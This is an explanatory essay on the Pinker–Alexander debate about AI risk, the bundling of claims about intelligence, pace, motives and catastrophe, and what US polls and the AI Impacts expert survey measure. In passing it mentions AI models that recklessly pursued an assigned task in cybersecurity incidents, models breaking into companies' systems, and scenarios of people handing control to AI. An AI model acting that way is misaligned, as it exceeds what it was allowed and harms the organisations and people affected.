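The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued with AI doomsayers for years. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates reward clever insults more than truth, and offered to argue in writing instead. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker answered in November with a much longer essay. The essayist Hollis Robbins (2026) then judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, in *Ayn Rand Scores the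 Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The piece is a satire, but Robbins usefully observes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

The table gives their positions on four subjects. Those on catastrophe, and Alexander's on motives, follow Robbins's summary.

| Subject | Pinker | Alexander | Do they answer each other? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | It is a mechanism good at some problems and not others, not a quantity that rises to omniscience | AI systems that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, so some are simply more intelligent | Yes |
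| Pace | Knowledge of the world requires observation and experiment | Each generation of AI beats the last, and nothing shows that progress will stop at human level | Only partly |
| Motives | An intelligent tool has no reason to develop a lust for domination | AI can have goals that its builders never intended | Only partly |
| Catastrophe | AI relies on chips and electricity that people supply | People will hand over control | Yes |

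Alexander's argument relies on only a modest claim about intelligence, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point AI will exceed people. Alexander adds that abilities correlate in humans, other primates and rats, and that the AI systems best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and predicting politics, often without specific training for either. Pinker can object that AI remains uneven, as the success rates of OpenAI's research agents show. But an uneven AI could still surpass people at hacking or persuasion, and Alexander's argument doesn't require omniscience. Pinker's point works better against anyone who assumes that an AI that excels at mathematics must also excel at running a coup.

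Alexander emphasizes Pinker's record on the pace of AI progress. Pinker doubted in 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent, and doubted in 2022 that larger models would fix GPT-3's failures at simple sums. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker was inferring slow progress from silly mistakes, and he was wrong each time. Marcus had a better argument for caution when he told Platformer that babies "double in size every month or two until they don't". Alexander accepts that AI's growth will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for where that will happen, and in particular none that it will happen just below human ability.

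However, Pinker's point about experiments has more to do with takeoff speed than with whether AI will overtake people. OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem within days because a proof doesn't require a laboratory. A trial of a cancer drug takes as long as the tumours take to respond, no matter who designs it. If a superintelligence had to learn much of what it needs from slow experiments like that, its progress beyond human level could be slow. The steady improvement of GPTs doesn't settle this, because it concerns progress up to human level. The two men are arguing about different claims here, and both could be right.

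Pinker has mocked people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination", a line quoted in a discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. His serious argument is that humans evolved to compete for rank, and an engineered tool needn't share that drive. Bostrom starts from much the same premise, that intelligence doesn't determine aims, but he takes it as a reason not to expect benevolence, while Pinker takes it as a reason not to expect malice.

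The commenters in that discussion complained that Pinker had ignored instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Pinker's joke doesn't address this argument, because the revenue-maximising AI described earlier has no lust for anything. Katja Grace does address it, by questioning whether AI systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly that they use every available means. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which the models recklessly pursued an assigned task, are better evidence for Alexander's more modest claim about unintended goals than for a general drive for power.

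Pinker and Alexander disagree about the same thing when they discuss catastrophe. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on chips and electricity gives people some insurance. Alexander thinks people will give that insurance up. Christiano's account of a world that has delegated its work to AI shows how they could do so without deciding to. In Pinker's favour, each act of delegation is a choice, and owners have a reason to choose carefully if they must pay for the harm their machines cause. How much time people would have to notice and reverse a bad choice depends on takeoff speed, where the two men were not addressing each other's claims.

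They also dispute whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. Carlsmith gave this criticism some support when he admitted that his own estimate moved with his mood. But the probability isn't necessarily low just because nobody can estimate it precisely. Pinker is also making an estimate when he calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, even though he doesn't give a number.

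Pinker also raised a better objection, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that the doomsayers reason by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He was asking to see each claim separately, though his own November essay doesn't always do this. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, and with Alexander's odds of extinction, which Pinker gives as between one in five and one in three. Pinker then notes that Alexander hasn't given dates for extinction, but that Alexander and his co-authors had considered 2027, six weeks away when Pinker was writing, the most likely year. They meant the most likely year for very powerful AI to arrive, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030. A reader could easily mistake the forecast about AI's power for a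 forecast of the end of the world.

### One feeling, two judgements

Carelessness explains some of these steps, but people who hold one belief about AI also tend to hold certain others. This may be because they judge a technology's risks and benefits from a single good or bad feeling about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) calls this the affect heuristic. It would explain why earlier studies found that the more useful people think something is, the less risky they think it is. Being useful doesn't make a thing less risky. If anything, actual risks and benefits should rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

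Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Australia to rate the risks of 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, and separately to rate their benefits. Twenty-eight of the students, chosen at random, had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had as long as they liked. If people rely on a quick feeling when they can't weigh the pros and cons, hurrying them should strengthen the link between the two ratings.

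Time pressure strengthened the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit for most items. A correlation of −1 would mean that the students who saw the most benefit in an item always saw the least risk in it, and 0 would mean no relationship. Averaged over the 23 items, the correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it. The correlation across each student's ratings of different items was also stronger under time pressure, at −0.45 compared with −0.33, but that difference was on the edge of statistical significance. In a second experiment, information designed to make people feel better or worse about something, such as nuclear power, changed their judgements of both its risks and its benefits.

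This was a small study of students, and AI wasn't on the list. The link was weak among students who took their time, which is encouraging because it suggests that people can judge risk and benefit separately if they stop to think. Someone reacting to a headline about AI is probably more like the students who were under time pressure.

Applied to AI, the heuristic predicts that people who like AI will call it useful and safe, and that people who dislike it will call it useless and dangerous. This fits the investors who want to build faster and the critics who consider chatbots both worthless and destructive. But it doesn't fit Newton's camps, where people who think AI is a sham don't expect superintelligence and people who are impressed by AI are afraid of it. It also doesn't fit Hubinger, who helps build something he thinks might kill everyone. Something other than whether they like AI must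 connect these people's beliefs.

### Loyalty

Belonging to a group could lead people to run the claims together. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and many people who worked on AI policy criticised it fiercely. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute as revealing a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those concerned about powerful AI in the future.

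When a claim signals which side someone is on, accepting it can hurt their standing with their own side. A campaigner against biased hiring software could agree that AI may be very powerful by 2035 without giving up any argument about hiring, but colleagues might take this as support for the other side. At Marx's book talk, Wennerberg asked why people protesting against data centres and people warning of extinction had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Group loyalty was also part of the quarrel between Pinker and Alexander. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that they can't be trusted because of their unconventional lifestyles. Pinker disputed this.

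These stories show hostility between groups, but they don't show that loyalty changes what people believe. People who had reached opposite conclusions by careful thought might quarrel just as bitterly. An experiment could test whether loyalty matters by showing people the same claim about AI, attributed at random to one camp or the other, and measuring whether their agreement depends on the attribution.

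### Good reasons for beliefs to go together

Beliefs can also cluster because some evidence bears on several claims. Anthropic's acceleration, for example, is evidence about both near-term power and takeoff speed. Evidence of power is also indirect evidence of risk, because an AI needs some capability to do much harm.

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that very powerful AI will exist by 2035. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 30% if such AI exists by then and 1% if it doesn't. Then AI solves a string of famous mathematical problems, and they raise the 40% to 70%. Their overall estimate of catastrophe should rise from about 13% to about 21%, although they have learned nothing new about what AI systems aim at. They aren't bundling the claims, because they haven't changed the 30%. To raise that figure as well because of the mathematical results, they would need a further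 argument, perhaps that more capable systems are better at hiding their aims.

Trust can also reasonably carry over from one claim to another. Few people can check METR's measurements or Carlsmith's premises, so most rely on whoever has been right before. Pinker's misses are a good reason to give less weight to his next prediction about what AI won't be able to do, but a much weaker reason to dismiss his opinion of what an AI would want. Alexander expected larger models to overcome GPT-3's mistakes, and they did, but that doesn't show he is right about extinction.

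## What do opinion polls measure when they ask about "AI"?

Two polls of Americans in 2025 seem to contradict each other. In an Ipsos poll, 42% said that AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41% said the reverse. In a Pew Research Center poll, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. A senator could cite Ipsos to argue that the public is undecided, or Pew to argue that it opposes AI by five to one.

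The two pollsters asked different questions. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Since December 2022, Pew Research Center (2026) has used the same wording to ask how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". People can answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and 38% did so in June 2025.

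Ipsos asked people to judge things they can already use, while Pew asked how they felt about AI turning up in more and more places. Someone who likes having a chatbot draft her emails but dreads AI in her children's school could agree with Ipsos's statement and also tell Pew she was concerned. Many people seem to have similarly mixed views. In its June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority were open to AI help with everyday tasks, but that far more people expected AI to erode creative thinking and close relationships than to improve them.

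A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference, and it happens to experts as well as the public. The gap between Ipsos and Pew is mostly not a framing effect, because their questions differ in ways that should change the answers. *What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that what people think about a thing isn't the same as how they feel about it. It also calls AI a "varied and shifting concept", so two people may answer the same question with different technologies in mind.

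### What people have in mind

In *What Do People Really Think About AI*, Second Raven tried to find out what people picture when a poll asks them about AI. On 30 October 2025 it asked 500 American adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed with Ipsos's statement, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had pictured virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured a future AI unlike anything they used.

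Their answers depended more on whose interests they had considered. Only 36% mentioned any effect on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or profits going to a few large companies. Of these, 31% said AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 39% disagreed. Among people who considered only what AI did for individuals, 62% said it had more benefits and 10% disagreed.

The 36% are about 180 people. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on each of their percentages would be about seven points. The difference between 62% and 31% is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 31% and 39% could be, so people who considered society may have been evenly divided. Second Raven names no authors, gives no margin of error, and recommends interviews like its own as part of the remedy for bad polling.

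Second Raven's conclusion that answers depended "entirely" on what people were thinking about is too strong. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had given their verdict, and someone who dislikes AI may cite job losses to justify an opinion formed for other reasons. To test whether thinking about society changes the verdict, Second Raven would have had to ask a randomly chosen half of the sample to think about society before answering.

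The study also didn't reproduce the poll it was meant to explain. Agreement led by 30 points in Second Raven's sample and by one point in Ipsos's. No mix of Second Raven's two groups gives Ipsos's result. If 65% of people had considered society, 42% would have agreed, as Ipsos found, but only 29% would have disagreed. Second Raven didn't ask Pew's question, so it can't show that the same people would have given Pew a gloomier answer.

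The closest independent parallel is Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, in which people explained in their own words why they were concerned or excited. They too gave reasons for a judgment they had already made. A simpler check is to ask people in the same survey how AI will affect society and how it will affect them. Pew's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that in February, 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. For its effect on them personally, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

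People do see AI's effects on themselves and on society differently, but in Pew's survey they were pessimistic about both. This may be because Pew asked about the next 20 years, whereas most of Second Raven's respondents were thinking of tools they already had. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* found that pessimism about AI's future effects was 14 points higher than pessimism about its effects so far.

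The gap may also have little to do with AI. In a poll from late May 2026, YouGov found people about evenly divided on whether AI would affect them positively or negatively, but far more pessimistic about the economy. YouGov adds that, on many subjects, Americans tend to view their own lives more positively than other Americans' lives.

### One technology, very different answers

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI's expected effect on 13 areas of life. The table shows some of its results alongside those of YouGov, Pew and the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The remaining respondents gave a neutral answer or weren't sure.

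| What people judged | Poll (all 2026) | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research, next 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 57% | 16% |
| Their own life | YouGov, May–June | 37% | 35% |
| Their own life, next 20 years | Pew Research Center, February | 23% | 31% |
| Their day-to-day life | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 34% | 53% |
| The United States, next 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 18% | 39% |
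| The economy | YouGov, May–June | 17% | 41% |
| Jobs, next 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 12% | 58% |
| Privacy and data security, next 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 6% | 69% |

When a pollster asks for one opinion of "AI", each respondent decides which of these to include and how much weight to give them. Results differ even for questions about "your own life". When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, its respondents were much more negative than YouGov's.

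Annenberg also divides its respondents by how much they use AI. Of those who hadn't used it in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country and 9% expected it to help. Those who had used it many times were evenly split, at 29% each. But the two groups were about equally worried about jobs and privacy. On jobs, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative effect, and on privacy the figures were 69% and 68%. If people judged everything about AI from a single good or bad feeling, as the affect heuristic suggests, heavy users should have been much less worried about both. People who find AI useful apparently don't conclude that it is harmless.

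Differently worded polls about AI and jobs get similar answers as long as they ask about jobs in general. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over 20 years, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected this over ten years. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. King's College London found a similar but smaller gap in Britain.

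That isn't necessarily wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, most workers would be right to expect that there would be fewer jobs and that they would keep theirs. The wording also matters more here. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that, at about the time of Quinnipiac's March poll, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. That question includes losing a few hours, which is less serious than becoming obsolete and which more people can imagine happening to them.

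Many of the people who expect AI to take jobs have a low opinion of its current abilities. YouGov found that 43% considered AI worse than people at thinking and reasoning, while 17% considered it better. Gallup's respondents on the whole rated AI below people at every task on its list, from driving to giving medical advice. People who expect job losses may think that AI will improve, or that employers will use it even if it does the work badly. Answers to a question about job losses don't separate predictions about AI's abilities from predictions about how companies will use it.

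### Too fast for what?

Answers about the pace of AI development are unusually consistent across polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". YouGov had found 65% saying "too fast" in the spring.

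"Too fast" combines a belief about speed with a judgement about how much speed is acceptable. In March, Quinnipiac asked about something close to the belief alone, and 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Some of them may be delighted with that pace, while someone who expected it may think it reckless.

None of these answers is about takeoff speed. A truck driver who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may just want more time to retrain. Anyone who cites the 64% as evidence that the public fears an intelligence explosion is adding a claim that was not in the poll.

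### From 22% to 73% on human survival

Estimates of how many Americans worry about extinction vary more than threefold. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The same month, about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). But in a poll that spring by the magazine The Argument, only 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). When YouGov asked about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

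One person could give all these answers on the same day. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 5%. She is concerned because even that chance of everybody dying is appalling, but she doesn't think extinction is likely, and she disagrees with Yudkowsky's claim that nobody would survive. Opinion may also have shifted between spring and September, after AI models broke into real companies' systems.

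Yudkowsky's claim is also conditional, so people's answers to it don't show whether they expect anyone to build superintelligence. A person could agree with the claim and not be worried because she thinks superintelligence can't be built.

The survival question doesn't specify how the disaster would happen. Quinnipiac followed it up by asking which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. So more people worry about misuse than misalignment when they have to choose, but they can worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

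Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. The others might care a great deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first, particularly as the extinction question, as reported, had no date, so the headline's "don't care" is unfair to them. But if a quarter of voters call human extinction from AI likely and don't rank AI among their top concerns, they may not mean by "likely" what a forecaster would.

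Politics seems to affect these answers as well. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, even though both groups lived through the same AI progress.

### What wording can't explain away

Although the answers depend heavily on the question, polls can still show a consistent pattern. Max Roser of the research site Our World in Data compared five surveys with different questions about feelings, harm and effects on society. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) shows that every survey found more negative views of AI than positive ones.

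The five surveys Roser chose all drew their samples at random, which rules out one common distortion. Many online polls rely instead on people who sign up to answer surveys, and their results can be very misleading. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, only 3% did.

The comparison also shows that more people choose harm than good whether or not pollsters offer a middle answer, though the size of the gap changes. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March, and 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. If the two polls were measuring the same opinion, removing the middle answer added 16 points to "harm" and 25 to "good". The people in the middle would then lean towards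 AI, and the 9% would greatly understate how many people think it does more good than harm.

Pew's 9% for "more excited than concerned" also needs careful interpretation. When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, 35% of respondents were at least somewhat excited and 80% were at least somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both.

People aren't answering at random. Annenberg questioned most of its respondents twice, about four months apart, and their two sets of answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pew has used identical wording in its surveys since late 2022, so a quirk of wording can't explain why the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer.

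Pew's figure has hardly changed since then. But the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share of Gallup respondents who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Americans disapprove of AI overall whichever question is used, but whether they have recently turned against it depends on the question.

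At least one poll is an exception to Roser's title. In March 2026 the non-profit Fathom found 40% of Americans excited about AI, 23% concerned and 35% both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). That makes 75% at least partly excited, more than double Quinnipiac's figure for the same month. This may be because Fathom's respondents used AI more. Nearly two thirds used it every week, while two thirds of respondents to Annenberg's survey at about that time had used it at least "a few times" in the past month, which is a lower threshold.

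Roser's finding also applies only to the United States. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. According to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful of the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, however, Annenberg found that the heaviest users were the least negative. Both findings can be true because countries differ in many ways besides how often people use chatbots.

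With random sampling and varied wording, pollsters can establish that Americans are unhappy about AI, but not which claim about AI they are unhappy about. A person who thinks chatbots are useless and a person who thinks they will soon take over the world both count as negative.

### Two questions with one answer

Pollsters make this problem worse when they ask a double-barrelled question, which covers two things but allows only one answer. For example, a patient whose doctor is friendly but incompetent can't answer the question "Is your doctor friendly and competent?"

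BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports on a Gallup survey that offered people two descriptions of AI. One was that AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people will learn to use to improve their lives and society. The other was that AI is quite different from earlier technologies and "threatens to harm humans and society". Forty-nine percent of respondents chose each description.

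Gallup combined whether AI is unusual and whether it is harmful into one question. Neither description fits someone who expects AI to be unlike anything before it and to cure most diseases, or someone who thinks it is an ordinary technology that will do ordinary damage, as cars and coal did. BetaNews's headline described the 49% as people who consider AI a threat, but some of them may only have meant that it is unusual.

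The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked these questions separately a few weeks later in a survey of 2,301 adults. Most thought AI about as important as the smartphone, and many compared it to electricity or the steam engine, according to the website Aigazine. Respondents were almost evenly split between thinking it would make life better, thinking it would make life worse, and thinking it was too early to tell. People can therefore expect AI to be very important without having decided whether it will be good.

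Gallup's item mentions using AI, how exceptional it is and the harm it may do, but not how fast it would outgrow human ability. A pollster could replace it with one question on each of the four claims that arguments about AI tend to bundle:

1. Over the past month, have AI tools saved you more time than they cost you, including the time you spent checking their work? (Yes / No / I haven't used any / Not sure)
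2. By the end of 2035, do you think there will be AI that can do most office jobs as well as the people who do them today? (Yes / No / Not sure)
3. Suppose AI does become as good as skilled people at most mental work. How long after that do you think it would take to become far better than the best experts in nearly every field? (Less than a year / One to ten years / More than ten years / It never would / Not sure)
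4. Suppose AI far better than the best experts does exist. How likely is it to cause a disaster by doing something that neither its makers nor its users wanted? (Very likely / Fairly likely / Not very likely / Not at all likely / Not sure)

The word "suppose" lets people who doubt that such AI will ever exist still say what they would expect from it. The fourth question excludes misuse, which would need its own question. The answer about saving time would still be an impression, and METR's programmers showed how wrong impressions can be, but it would be about only one thing. The pollster could also compare each person's four answers to see whether people who find AI useful are less afraid of it, or whether those who expect it soon also expect it to improve explosively.

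These questions are harder to answer than Gallup's. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that her team asks about broad attitudes and avoids technical language, and that on some questions about AI around a fifth of people choose "not sure". The share would probably be higher for the question about takeoff, which few people outside the field have had reason to consider. The question would still be worth asking, because if half the public has no view on how fast AI would surpass human ability, politicians ought to know that before they claim to speak for the public.

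## What do surveys of AI experts measure?

In one survey, two groups of AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart in answer to questions that look nearly the same. This is surprising because researchers have thought about the subject far more than most people who answer opinion polls, so small changes of wording should affect their answers less.

That survey was the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues. Of these, 2,778 took part, more than in any earlier survey of the field. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

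The forecasts are now out of date. In aggregate, the researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one less than three years later. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later round, from 2024, and its subtitle summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Those researchers also answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

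The design of the 2023 survey has held up better than the dates its respondents predicted. AI Impacts often wrote several versions of a question and randomly assigned each respondent one of them. Two large random groups should hold similar opinions on average, so if their answers differ widely, the difference between the versions is almost certainly the cause.

### Every task or every job

In one version, AI Impacts asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, it asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both times, it told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it.

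Each researcher gave three points on a forecast, such as the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50% in each round. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2016 figures.

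| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The earlier date is 24 years after the last survey, and the later one is 93 years after it. The order is also odd, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

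Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the people forecasting tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Their average forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or roughly 30% by 2037 if the probability rose steadily. The forecast for occupations was only 10% by 2037. For disruption alone to account for that difference, researchers would have to think there was a two-in-three chance of a disaster halting progress before 2037. That seems unlikely, since 68% of them thought good outcomes from such AI were more likely than bad ones.

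The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before forecasting when all labour would be automated, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and the most popular category was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. AI Impacts could test this by giving the same examples to half of the people who forecast tasks.

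In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two more possibilities, based on trying out the questions on people. Some respondents may think of a "task" as desk work but remember that a job can involve manual work. Others may have forecast when employers would replace their workers, despite the instruction. A researcher who did that was bundling diffusion into an answer about capability. If either explanation is right, the two groups were forecasting different things, and both dates could be reasonable.

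A third estimate is close to the date for all tasks. AI Impacts asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because machines can't do every task until the slowest area reaches that level, and the calculation uses the median area.

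### A year or a probability

The dates depended on how the question was asked, as well as on how the definition was worded. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines able to do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away among researchers who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

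A difference in meaning can't explain this gap, because a researcher with a complete forecast could read both answers off the same curve. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057. It gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Anyone who prefers a different weighting can use Tom Adamczewski's new code for the data, which AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

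### Takeoff as a separate question

Unlike most pollsters, AI Impacts asked about takeoff separately. It told researchers to suppose that machines could already do every task, and then asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

Researchers were more receptive to the idea when it was put in general terms. AI Impacts summarised an argument that if AI did nearly all research, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being "broadly correct". The two answers are compatible, since the argument is only that the feedback loop *could* have this effect, and faster technological progress needn't make AI better at every profession within two years. But quoting the even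 chance without the 10% could give the impression that AI researchers expect a fast takeoff.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, while the medians on takeoff did not change. As a group, the researchers treated a year of rapid progress as evidence about when AI would match people, but not about how fast it would then surpass them. Individual researchers may have changed their minds without moving the medians, but this result is what one would expect if people hold the two claims separately.

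### Four questions about catastrophe

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said that researchers put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 5%. That figure has since appeared in policy papers. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had asked four questions about catastrophe. Each respondent was meant to answer the one in the bottom row and one of the other three.

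| Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same | Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same | Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Something extremely bad, such as human extinction | The existence of AI that can do every task | None ("in the long run") | 5% | 9% |

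"Future AI advances" covers nearly everything, including misuse, misalignment and an accidental war that AI helped to start. "Human inability to control" AI leaves out misuse. The question about control got higher answers, although they should have been lower because it covers fewer disasters.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The means differ by 3.2 points, which is about 2.7 times the standard error, given samples of 1,321 and 661 people and the spread of their answers. The means also differed in the same direction in 2022. The doubling of the median is less impressive than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

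One possible reason is that naming a cause brings a disaster to mind. Another is that the question can be read in two ways. AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction". A hurried reader might take the inability as given and estimate only the probability that it would lead to extinction. This conditional probability would usually be higher.

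The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought the limit explained some of the differences between answers, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

The low mean in the bottom row is harder to explain. "Extremely bad" would seem to include extinction as well as other outcomes, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Researchers also had to assume that very powerful AI would exist, which should raise the risk further. But they answered by dividing 100% among several outcomes, from very good to very bad, and may have felt that every outcome deserved a share. The same commenter made a stranger suggestion, that some people think severe disempowerment of humanity would be good and so wouldn't count it as a bad outcome.

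Even for a single question, the headline depends on whether a journalist reports the median or the mean. Half of the researchers in the top row answered 5% or less, but a minority gave such high figures that the mean was 16.2%. The headline "AI researchers see a one-in-six chance of catastrophe" would have been about as accurate, and about as misleading, as the ones that appeared.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected in Scientific American that the questions assume somebody will build AI that surpasses people. This is true of the question in the bottom row but not of the other three, where a sceptic could put the chance near zero because they think such AI will never exist. The assumption in the bottom row is harmless as long as anyone who quotes the answer also states the assumption.

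### Who answered

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader of the paper suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI hadn't bothered to open the survey, and would have answered differently from those who took it.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, whereas many should have quit on reaching the questions about extinction if those put people off. Among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, Grace found the same median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

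That last result is the most persuasive, because people who campaign against AI risk could hardly say they had never thought about it. It makes a large bias towards worried researchers unlikely. Some people may still have skipped the survey because they consider such forecasts worthless, and Grace knows of a few who avoided it because of their opinions.

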